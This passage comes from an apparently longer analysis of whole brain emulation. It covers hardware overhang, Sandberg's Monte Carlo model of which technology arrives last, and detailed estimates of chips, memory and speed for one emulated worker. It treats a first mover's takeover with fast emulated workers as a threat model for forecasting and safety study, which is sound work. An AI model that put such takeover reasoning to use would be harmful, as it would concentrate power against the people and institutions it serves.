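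All this assumes the sellers know what their customer is doing. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman's private company hides the source of its products behind an existing business, so its suppliers might take it for an ordinary buyer. A chipmaker also loses control of its chips once it sells them, while a cloud company can switch off the machines it rents out. And a single seller's refusal achieves little if the customer can go to another.

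*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that how much warning sellers would get depends on whether scanning, computers or brain models are ready last. In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Hanson conceded that one group might suddenly make the last breakthrough in brain modelling when the computing for an emulation already cost far less than a human wage. That group could gain enormous wealth, and if it believed it was in a war for survival, it might try to turn the breakthrough into overwhelming military power. It could rent machines for a large first workforce before its suppliers knew they had a reason to refuse.

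## The view that it depends on which technology arrives last

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, thinks a first mover could grow slowly or very fast, depending on which technology arrives last. If scanning and neuroscience are ready before computing power, the first emulation will run as soon as somebody can barely afford the computer, and further copies will have to wait until computing gets cheaper. If the computers are ready first, they will keep getting cheaper while the scientists finish their work, so the first mover can run many copies as soon as one works.

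People who write about AI call this a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines it as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software. If the software arrives before there is enough hardware, powerful systems stay rare because each one costs so much.

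A little arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the price of computing halves every D years, and the science is finished L years after a project could first afford the hardware for one emulation. On the first day, the same budget then buys

2^(L/D) emulations.

If the price of hardware halves every 2.5 years, a project that can already afford to run one emulation but has to wait ten years for another technology could start with 16, or with about 1,000 after a 25-year wait. If hardware arrives last, the project would start with one and need 25 years to reach about 1,000, unless it found more money or better software.

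### Why an early breakthrough might be gentler

Shulman and Sandberg first made this argument about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), at a conference in Munich in October 2010. They examined a common forecast that computing power to match the human brain will be cheap within several decades and the software will follow within two more, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. The forecast is weak where it assumes that software will soon follow cheap hardware. Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer* that computing had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that progress depended on rare ideas and on experiments that had to be done one after another.

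If the software is easy, human-level AI should arrive early, on a machine near the limit of what researchers can afford, and could then multiply only about as fast as computing got cheaper. If the software is hard, AI should arrive late, when plenty of hardware is available, and the change would be very sudden. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He thought society would be unprepared for a sudden one, and that the strong advantage of being first would tempt projects to neglect safety. He therefore suggested speeding up work on emulation, hoping it would arrive while hardware was still scarce, but warned that slow progress in neuroscience might delay it long enough to create a hardware overhang for emulation too.

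Anna Salamon, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented joint work with Shulman that made this outcome look likely. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she called computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck. Like Yudkowsky, she multiplied the leader's head start by the speed of its emulations. If enough hardware were already available, a four-year lead, such as the United States had with the atomic bomb, would become 4,000 years of thinking time at a thousand times human speed. Salamon hoped the leader would use this time to make AI safe, but it could equally use it for conquest. At five times human speed, about the most that one recent estimate allows on current machines, the same lead would give only 20 years.

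Rivals can also use an overhang. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, lists among the effects of more hardware less chance for people to respond during the transition and a better chance of success for small projects. A small team that found the last piece of neuroscience could rent the machines it needed, but so could the next team to find it. The overhang therefore raises the value of a few months' lead but doesn't lengthen it. If the last piece is a short list of equations that one employee could leak, the leaks Hanson expects matter more than the price of computing.

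The claim that a late transition must be sudden holds only if we know roughly how much computing a mind needs, and nobody knows this for brain emulation. If an emulation must track individual molecules, it could arrive very late because powerful enough hardware took so long to develop. The first copies would then be expensive and growth would be slow. Sandberg's own later work contains many such cases.

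### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the order of arrival. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, works out what follows, and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each with its own values for these inputs:

- The level of biological detail an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, with a spread of about one level on the roadmap's scale. This fixes how many operations per second an emulation takes.
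- The money available for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
- The future price of computing, from an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resampling of historical data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. The curve rises steeply and then levels off.
- The year when serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at some point in the following 30 years.
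- The time that scanning then takes, with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten.
- The time that neuroscience takes from the same starting year, with a much wider standard deviation of 30 years.

Hardware is ready in the first year when the budget is enough to buy the computing power to run one emulation in real time. The emulation arrives when the last of hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready.

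Hardware came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first became possible. He chose that sum because a human-level emulation costing about a million dollars would roughly compete with a human worker. Where hardware came last, a million dollars bought between 0.001 and 1 emulations, because the whole budget bought exactly one and budgets ranged from a million dollars to a billion. With a billion-dollar budget, the first mover would own a single emulation that cost about a thousand times the competitive price.

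When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number of emulations per million dollars could be enormous. The region containing half of the scenarios stayed below 1,000, but the 25% percentile reached several billion and the 10% percentile reached 10¹⁶. These extremes occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling computing prices. They also depend on the long-run price curve, which is so uncertain that its 90% interval for 2100 covers about 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg was unsure how plausible such cases are, and they are poor evidence that a first mover would have billions of workers. At the more ordinary result of tens or hundreds of workers per million dollars, a company with a billion dollars would have tens or hundreds of thousands of workers.

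The order of arrival also affects how much warning others get and how varied the first emulations are. If hardware comes last, researchers will have had working emulations of small animals for years, and everybody will be able to see that the only remaining obstacle is the larger size of the human brain. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come after most people have stopped paying attention because progress stalled for so long. If scanning comes last, the first mover may run many copies of very few people, the workforce Shulman thought most likely to stay united.

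Katja Grace, who led the discussion in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, thought a sudden jump was worth taking seriously because emulation would copy a finished design from nature, and a nearly complete copy may be worth very little. Most technologies improve step by step because engineers design each version. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that emulation was unusually likely to bring a large jump if imaging and computing became good while neuroscience stayed bad. But he thought this combination somewhat unlikely, because people who learned more about the brain would probably use that knowledge to build other kinds of AI first.

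### How far the result depends on the price of computing

The split between the three technologies depends heavily on the price data. An earlier version of the model used figures that the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001, and Sandberg also tried a plain exponential curve, in which computing gets cheaper forever at a steady rate.

| Price data and curve | Hardware never good enough | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
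|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Exponential | 0% | 2115 | 2101–2129 | usually | seldom | seldom |

Hardware is the last obstacle less often with the Nordhaus data, even though they give a more pessimistic long-run forecast for computing, because the last three columns cover only scenarios in which emulation arrives. With the Nordhaus data, most scenarios in which the brain is hard to compute never produce an emulation, so the scenarios that remain are the easy ones. Counting the failures as cases where hardware was the obstacle gives a share of about 65% with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data. The two versions therefore give similar estimates of how often hardware is the main problem, but different estimates of how often that problem is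 eventually solved.

Hanson praised the model but objected to its S-curve, which makes the cost of computing fall to a floor within a few decades and stay there forever. In many scenarios, artificial brains therefore always cost more than natural ones. Hanson found this wildly implausible. He thought progress might slow, but not stop while manufactured computers were still so much worse than biological tissue. He added that a fixed limit on the budget implies that the economy stops growing too.

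Both complaints seem right, and correcting them could strengthen the case Hanson opposes. If computing keeps getting cheaper quickly, or project budgets grow, hardware arrives sooner, scanning or neuroscience more often arrives last, and overhangs become more common. Sandberg's exponential curve does not show this because it follows the slow average over many decades and misses the faster progress after 2000. It mostly gives a very late arrival with little spare hardware, a combination that Sandberg himself said in 2010 was hard to defend.

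The model assumes that the hardware needed for one emulation stays fixed within each scenario, so it leaves out software improvements after an expensive first success. If engineers could quickly make the emulation a thousand times more efficient, even an emulated worker that first cost a billion dollars would soon be competitive. The model also counts only processing, on the assumption that computers would have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. That assumption now looks weak, because Zanichelli and colleagues name memory as one of the main limits.

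Electricity could also limit the number of copies. In most scenarios the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. Sandberg did not include energy costs in the budget, so the model probably underestimates the cost of early emulations somewhat.

### Whether sooner is safer

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked on security and digital rights, wrote *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) with Sandberg. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because the slower processors of the time would make its effects more gradual.

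The advice to finish the science early makes sense for a given difficulty of the brain. Whatever amount of computing an emulation needs, finishing the science ten years earlier gives the first mover ten years' less progress in hardware. This does not mean that an early arrival is safer than a late one. In Sandberg's simulation, the scenarios in which neuroscience or scanning came last tended to happen earlier than those in which hardware did, so an early arrival was often a sudden one.

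Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist from the start. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It partly conflicts with the preference for a gradual transition, because understanding would then come last, and computers would keep improving in the meantime. Much would depend on who held the scans. If dozens of groups had them, a leaked discovery could give them all emulations within weeks, whereas a single group that held all the scans would start with a large workforce.

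Eckersley and Sandberg's other main conclusion is that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over their processors. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. A thief would not need the money or the suppliers' consent that limit an honest buyer. Nearly all of Hanson's case therefore depends on secure ownership, including the idea that rising prices or a seller's refusal could slow the first mover.

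Enforceable rights restrain a company much more than they restrain a government. Shulman thinks the first mover would most likely be a state that assigns its country's server farms to the project, which a state can do by changing the law. Its rivals would still have secure control of their own machines, so the first mover could use only the hardware inside its borders.

The two also argued that how openly to develop the technology depends on computer security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept safe from intruders, the two favoured open development, with published methods and free software. If computers are deeply insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They leaned tentatively towards openness. For the question of takeover, open development has the clear advantage of shortening the lead, whichever technology comes last.

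### What looks likely to come last now

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to neuroscience as the last to arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a lack of data as a more fundamental limit on brain models than hardware. Researchers rarely have both the wiring and the neural activity of the same animal. Even when they do, recording the activity often isn't enough to determine the model's constants, so they have to disturb particular cells and observe the effects. Scanning has improved much faster. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish.

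*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on whether emulation could help with AI safety, locates the gap more precisely, in the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. The equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are well established, but these rules are not, because a scan destroys the tissue and so can show each synapse only once. Without them, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. This makes a complete surprise less likely than Sandberg feared. A project would probably have a human model that thinks briefly before it had one that could hold a job, and if it showed anybody the first, rivals and chip sellers would know to expect the second.

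Sufficient hardware may already exist by the standard of the 2014 simulation. The memo estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, rented for about $40,000 an hour. At Miller's ratio of rent to price, such a machine would cost about $400 million, well below Sandberg's limit of $1 billion. But a million dollars would buy only 0.0025 emulations, and the memo estimates that an hour of emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior human professional's work. If scientists solved the remaining problems tomorrow, the first mover would have very few emulated workers, each far more expensive than a human professional.

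So the size of the overhang depends on how much longer the science takes. The table starts from a price of $400 million in 2026 and assumes that an emulation always needs the same hardware. It gives the price of one emulation and of 14,000 researchers, the number a first mover would need to double its knowledge in six months in the earlier example with λ at 1. The two rates of progress are illustrative.

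| Science finished in | One emulation, price halving every 2.5 years | 14,000 researchers | One emulation, price halving every 4 years | 14,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $130 million | $1.8 trillion | $200 million | $2.8 trillion |
| 2048 | $900,000 | $13 billion | $8.8 million | $124 billion |
| 2068 | $3,500 | $49 million | $280,000 | $3.9 billion |

Schons dates a human emulation to the late 2040s, near the point where an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. Neuroscience would then have come last, but the first mover would have only a modest overhang, and possibly none if prices fell slowly. A further delay of 20 years, which Schons considers quite possible, would let an ordinary company afford the same workforce. Memory would also have to get cheaper at these rates, because the memo's chip count depends mainly on how many chips it takes to store the synapses.

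Advanced AI could bring emulation early enough for the 2030 row to apply. The memo expects AI that can do nearly all intellectual work to arrive before emulation, probably within five to ten years, and then to remove most of the delays in neuroscience. Growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human brain would still take about six months at best, and more likely over a year. Emulation would then arrive decades sooner than Schons expects, while hardware was still expensive, but the memo argues that AI systems would do the same work far more cheaply. On this path, rapid AI progress would make a takeover by the owner of emulations less likely, but it would not prevent one by the owner of the AI.

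All of these prices scale with how much hardware one emulation needs, and finishing the neuroscience could change that amount. Christiano noted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that people who understand the brain better can emulate it with less computing, because they know which details they can leave out. If the final discovery cut the requirement a thousandfold, 14,000 researchers would cost about $2 billion even in 2030.

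## How much hardware one emulated worker needs

The estimate that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips comes from a long calculation in the 2026 memo. The memo's author, who posts as djbinder, has a doctorate in physics and works as a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendix containing the arithmetic. The calculation needs checking because changing almost any step would alter the result by a factor of two or more.

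### From neurons to chips

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second for a human brain. The 2025 survey of the field uses two models towards the lower end of that range. The simple one uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier. The detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how ions flow through the membrane of each. Its synapses also become stronger or weaker for a short time after use. Both models leave out the lasting changes by which a brain learns.

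The memo starts from the detailed model. The computer advances it in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. In each step a neuron needs about 345 operations and a synapse only 8, but synapses are far more numerous:

neurons: 86 × 10⁹ × 345 × 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

synapses: 170 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the total. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 H100s. The survey's comparison with AI data centres looks much more favourable because it uses a chip speed about 15 times higher. Chips reach that speed only with special circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Running an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications, but a brain is sparsely connected, so the memo assumes that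 these circuits would not help to simulate one.

Moving the data takes even more hardware than the arithmetic. To update a synapse, the chip has to read about 16 bytes from memory. Reading 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second comes to 27,000 petabytes per second, and an H100 can read only about 0.003 petabytes per second, so the simulation would need nine million chips. If the chips could avoid nine-tenths of this traffic by reusing data they had already fetched, it would still need 900,000. The memo gives a range of 400,000 to one million for a simulation that works this way.

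### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

Most of this work is unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of the steps no signal reaches a given synapse. In between, the synapse's variables simply decay towards their resting values, and a short formula gives the result after any length of time:

x(t) = x(t₀) · exp(−(t − t₀)/τ)

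Here x is the distance from the resting value, t₀ is the time of the last signal, and τ is the time in which x shrinks to about 37% of its value. The computer does not need to update the synapse until the next signal arrives, and can then do so in one step of about 100 operations. At one signal per second, the synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, which is 800 times fewer. At three signals per second, it needs about 270 times fewer.

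The saving for the whole brain is much smaller because the neurons still need an update at every step. These updates take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is now about 95% of the work, so the total falls only 44-fold. In practice it would fall less, because signals go to synapses scattered across memory and many chips, and processors handle scattered data badly. The memo assumes a 10- to 50-fold saving. That range is partly a guess, because published tests of this method on graphics chips cover only networks small enough for one chip.

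Including the rules for learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, but storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the chip's speed, so these two further adjustments roughly cancel out. The memo concludes that about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic. It seems to count the benefit of shorter numbers twice, by both halving the number of operations and doubling the chip's speed, so the result should be about 10,000. This does not change the final estimate, because holding all the synapses in memory takes more than 10,000 chips.

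### Checking the memory figure

A synapse takes up memory even when the computer is not updating it. According to the memo's main text, an emulation needs 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which is mostly above the stated range of 10,000 to 40,000.

The appendix explains the difference. With learning included, the synapses need about 5 petabytes, or 3.5 if their values are stored as shorter numbers. That requires 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000 and treats as the pessimistic case. The other two cases assume engineers can also prune, or delete, the weakest synapses. Moderate pruning leaves 2 petabytes, or 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 20,000 and uses as its central estimate. Aggressive pruning leaves 1 petabyte, or 12,500 chips, rounded to 10,000. The main text describes pruning as a possible further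 saving, although two of its three cases already include it.

The table shows the unrounded number of chips at each step, and the cost at the memo's price of $2 per chip per hour. The first two rows leave out learning.

| Method | What limits it | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | Arithmetic | 209,000 | $420,000 |
| The same, avoiding nine-tenths of the memory traffic | Reading memory | 900,000 | $1.8 million |
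| Update on arrival of a signal, no pruning | Memory capacity | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| The same with moderate pruning | Memory capacity | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| The same with aggressive pruning | Memory capacity | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The central estimate of 20,000 chips is more likely too low than too high for a detailed emulation built with today's methods. According to the appendix, the variables involved in learning may need their full 32 bits. Memory would then fall only to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips without pruning. The number of synapses may also be too small. The memo's 170 trillion is about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons puts the real number at 3,000 to 6,000, five to ten times the Fudan model's 600. That would multiply the memory by 1.5 to 3 and raise the central estimate to between 30,000 and 60,000 chips.

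Schons also arrives at 20,000 processors for a human brain, but this only weakly supports the memo because he calculates the number differently. He assumes the simplest possible neurons and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. Each processor would then have to perform 500 trillion operations per second, about seven times the memo's estimate for an H100 on this kind of work. He adds that the processors would still spend most of their time moving data.

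By the memo's figures, the American supercomputer El Capitan could hold one complete emulation without pruning. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. According to the survey, such a supercomputer typically costs $600 million, not far from the $400 million estimated above for 20,000 H100s.

Because memory sets the limit, a chip with twice the memory would halve the number needed even if it calculated no faster. Estimates of the world's computing power usually count "H100-equivalents", meaning hardware that matches one H100 in arithmetic speed, so they can be misleading about how many emulations the hardware could hold.

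### How fast an emulation could run

All the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. A step can last at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) at human speed, and 100/s microseconds at s times human speed. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine microseconds for synapses and messages. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is less than the neurons alone need. This is why the memo's limit is about five times human speed.

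Adding chips would leave each one fewer neurons to calculate but raise the cost per emulation. But at a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. This limit on speed may be somewhat looser, because signals between distant neurons take time in a real brain too, so chips that hold distant regions could exchange messages less often. The thousandfold speeds in Shulman's and Salamon's scenarios would still require very different hardware.

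Even five times human speed looks optimistic, because the memo's figures for memory traffic imply a lower limit. If each synapse receives one signal per second, reading and updating the synapses in real time moves about 11 petabytes per second, or about 6 after moderate pruning. Together, 20,000 H100s can move at most 60 petabytes per second, but by the memo's estimate, scattered data would reduce this to 10% to 30%, or 6 to 18 petabytes per second. With pruning, the emulation would then run at one to three times human speed. If neurons fired three times as often, it might run slower than a living person.

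A first maker with this hardware therefore could not replace a million researchers with 1,000 who think a thousand times as fast. A six-month lead would give each emulation between six and eighteen months of thinking time.

### What the largest simulation managed

The best practical test so far is the Fudan University model, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). It ran on 14,012 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Its speed was the often-quoted 1/120 of natural speed when its neurons fired about 30 times a second, and 1/65 when they fired seven times a second.

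The neurons fired about a quarter as often in the second case, but the run took only 45% less time, so much of the time must have gone to work that does not depend on firing. If the trend continued down to one firing per second, the model would still run about 50 times slower than real time. An emulation would therefore probably not speed up in full proportion to how rarely its neurons fire.

In other ways the model was much easier to run than the one in the memo. It had simple neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses and time steps ten times as long, and it left out learning and the time signals take to travel. But the processors it ran on each had only a fifth of an H100's memory.

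In a companion paper, *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explained why their processors spent so much time waiting. They found that some small blocks of brain tissue send out up to 35 times as many connections as others. A processor that holds a busy block has to send and receive far more messages, and the rest must wait for it. By choosing more carefully which neurons to put on which processor, the team cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half.

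Earlier simulations give some idea of how much further such improvements might go. Lu and colleagues list two large runs on the same Japanese supercomputer, the K computer. The first used 82,944 nodes and took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a network with 11.1 trillion synapses. A later run used 63,504 nodes and took 322 seconds for 24.5 trillion synapses, so each node handled about 22 times as many synapses in the same time. Better software doesn't explain the whole gain, because the later model also connected neurons according to their distance from one another, which probably reduced the number of long-range messages. The makers of an emulation couldn't choose connections to gain speed, because they would have to use those of the scanned brain.

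Nobody has yet run even a simplified human-sized model at close to human speed. The memo's estimate assumes that engineers can speed up such a model 65- to 120-fold while also making it more detailed. Newer chips and better software might well make this possible, but nobody has tested that at the necessary scale.

### What an hour of emulated work costs

The memo compares the rent of $40,000 an hour with $200 an hour for a senior professional. The ratio is 200 if the emulation runs at human speed and 40 if it runs at five times that speed. With the lower limit of one to three times human speed, the ratio is about 70 to 200.

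For an emulation to cost the same as a human worker, the number of chips it uses must be

chips = (hourly wage × speed) / (price per chip-hour)

At human speed, an emulation could use up to 200 × 1 / 2 = 100 H100s and still compete on cost. The memo's central estimate is 200 times that limit. At three times human speed, the limit would be 300 H100s.

The earlier examples assumed even cheaper emulations. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, an emulated engineer can run on 50 H100s if its computing costs $200,000 a year, but on only 12 if it costs $50,000. On today's chips, Shulman's argument therefore requires emulations several hundred times more efficient than those the memo describes.

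Cheaper hardware would eventually close the gap. If the price halved every 2.5 years, a 200-fold reduction would take 19 years, and if it halved every four years it would take 31. The right rate depends on which part of the computer sets the limit. At the growth rates reported in the 2025 survey, peak arithmetic speed doubles about every 15 months, memory speed every three years and the speed of links between chips every four. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan performs about 42,000 times as many operations per second as a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Forecasts based on the falling price of arithmetic, including Sandberg's simulation, are therefore probably too optimistic about how soon emulations will become cheap.

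### Why matching a brain's abilities may take far less

A much lower estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does. He considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. About 15 H100s can perform 10¹⁵ ordinary operations per second, and renting them costs $30 an hour.

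Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform its tasks. He also compared parts of the brain with computer programs that do similar work, such as recognising images, and used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. His figures assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They also cover any system that performs as well as a brain, including simulations that are not emulations.

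His range and the memo's calculation are closer on arithmetic than they look. Updating synapses only when signals arrive takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is within his plausible range. Simulating the neurons in detail raises the total above that range. If simple neuron models are good enough, an emulation might need only a few hundred H100s for its arithmetic.

The larger disagreement is about memory, which Carlsmith deliberately set aside by assuming there would be enough. An emulation costs the same as a $200 worker if it runs on a hundred H100s, which together hold 8 terabytes. That is less than half a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses, and the memo estimates that describing a synapse takes about 100 bits. Storing the numbers at lower precision could not by itself make an emulation fit.

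A simulation can save memory by recalculating the brain's wiring instead of storing it. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store a simulated brain's synapses, so his program regenerated them at every step. This works if the wiring follows a rule that the program can repeat. An emulation has to store the details that no such rule predicts, because a person's memories and skills depend on them.

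### What could reduce the requirement

Pruning is the most direct way to reduce the hardware needed, because it reduces both memory and arithmetic. A minority of synapses are much stronger than the rest, so deleting the weakest 50% to 90% might make little difference to how the brain behaves. This would reduce memory two- to tenfold, but nobody has tested it on a detailed brain model. It may also be riskier for a worker than for a short demonstration, because learning might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses. Even a tenfold reduction would only bring the 44,000 chips needed without pruning down to 4,400, which is 44 times too many to compete with a $200 worker.

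Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 is a safer way to save memory, but it saves less, because part of the data for each synapse is the address of the neuron it connects to, which can't be shortened in the same way. Without the variables for learning, this change reduces a synapse from 16 bytes to 10. The memo's calculations already include this saving.

Simpler neurons would reduce the arithmetic but hardly affect the memory. However, a faithful model may need hundreds of compartments per neuron. If the arithmetic for neurons grew in proportion to the number of compartments, using a hundred instead of five would multiply it by 20. The neurons alone would then require about 46,000 H100s, and arithmetic would again matter as much as memory.

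The largest reduction in hardware might come from distillation, training a smaller artificial neural network to imitate the emulation. The smaller network would not have to store the original synapses. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on the signals that pass through it, and every second of running the emulation would produce a huge amount of training data. If engineers could train only on what the emulation says and does, they would need to run it for far longer. Running it for a year at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost about $350 million.

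The memo's author thinks imitating the next few seconds of an emulation's behaviour would probably take fairly little computing power, but is much less confident that this is true of imitating how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months. A network could imitate those few seconds well and still lack the judgement that made the original worker valuable. That might not matter for routine work, but it could matter a great deal for the research on which Shulman's argument depends.

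If distillation did work, the first mover would benefit very quickly. A team that cut the number of chips each worker needs from 20,000 to 100 could run 200 workers on the machine that had run one, without buying more chips.

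## Whether ordinary computers would do or special chips must be made

If engineers could distil an emulation into an ordinary neural network, AI chips would suit it well, because they are designed for such networks. They are poorly suited to an emulation that keeps the original synapses. The first maker could still run such an emulation on AI chips, but it might have to wait for special chips before it could afford many copies or run them much faster than a human brain.

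### Why a brain model wastes an AI chip

The 2026 memo's calculation already counts an AI chip's matrix circuits as idle, but the other circuits also spend much of their time waiting for data. For each spike (a pulse from one neuron), the processor must handle a few thousand synapses, whose target neurons are scattered across memory. It fetches a few bytes and does a little arithmetic for each synapse, whereas in AI work it uses each number many times before fetching the next.

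The largest run so far had this problem even though its machine was not built around AI chips. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program performed 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. The messages between processors were also too small, averaging 357 bytes. A network link works at full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so a message sent alone would use about 4% of the link's capacity. The team bundled messages going the same way and sent many of them before they were due, which was possible because signals take time to travel through a real brain. Together these changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

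Graphics chips lose more time because they have to start several small programs at every step of the simulation. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that starts four, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. That adds up to at least 10 microseconds for every 100 microseconds of brain time, so the simulator could not run faster than ten times human speed even if the calculations took no time.

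A first mover would also pay for memory speed it could not use. By the figures given earlier, a real-time emulation without pruning occupies about 5 petabytes and moves about 11 petabytes per second, so it goes through its whole memory roughly twice a second. An H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second. Even allowing for scattered data, slower and cheaper memory should be enough if a processor is close to it. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The 18,432 nodes together have more than 10 petabytes, enough to store two complete emulations, though Feng and colleagues found that their simulation ran faster with the synapses in fast memory.

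### What special chips do differently

Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, place memory beside many small processors. Each processor simulates its own neurons and does little until a spike arrives. Spikes travel as very small packets over a network designed to carry them. Steve Furber, who led the design of SpiNNaker, an early machine of this kind, told Scientific American that the connections in conventional supercomputers were "much less well suited to real-time brain modeling".

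Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 small processor cores on each chip. According to the reference page *SpiNNaker 2*, each chip has a capacity of 152,000 neurons and 152 million synapses, has 2 gigabytes of main memory, and draws 2 to 5 watts. *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) reports that a machine in Dresden can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. At 152,000 neurons per chip, that takes about 33,000 chips, which would draw 66 to 165 kilowatts.

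Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is about the size of a microwave oven. Its 1,152 chips have room for 1.15 billion neurons, can run them at 20 times the speed of a human brain and draw at most 2,600 watts. Intel called it the largest neuromorphic system in the world in 2024. Others have since claimed that title for the Dresden machine and for China's Darwin Monkey, which simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses (Pereira, 2025, *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*).

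BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, differs most from ordinary computers. It gives every neuron its own analogue circuit, in which voltages behave like those in a real neuron, and fits the network on a single silicon wafer. Senk and colleagues put its speed at 10,000 times real time, the speed Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. But a wafer can't yet hold the roughly 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. A human brain would need more than 800,000 wafers, and passing signals between them would probably slow the system down.

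Counting neurons makes these machines look closer to a human brain than they are. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, while a human brain has an estimated 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,330. Intel rates the machine with 8-bit synapses, whereas describing a synapse takes about 100 bits, according to an estimate in the 2026 memo. Intel also says that Hala Point is not intended for neuroscience modelling.

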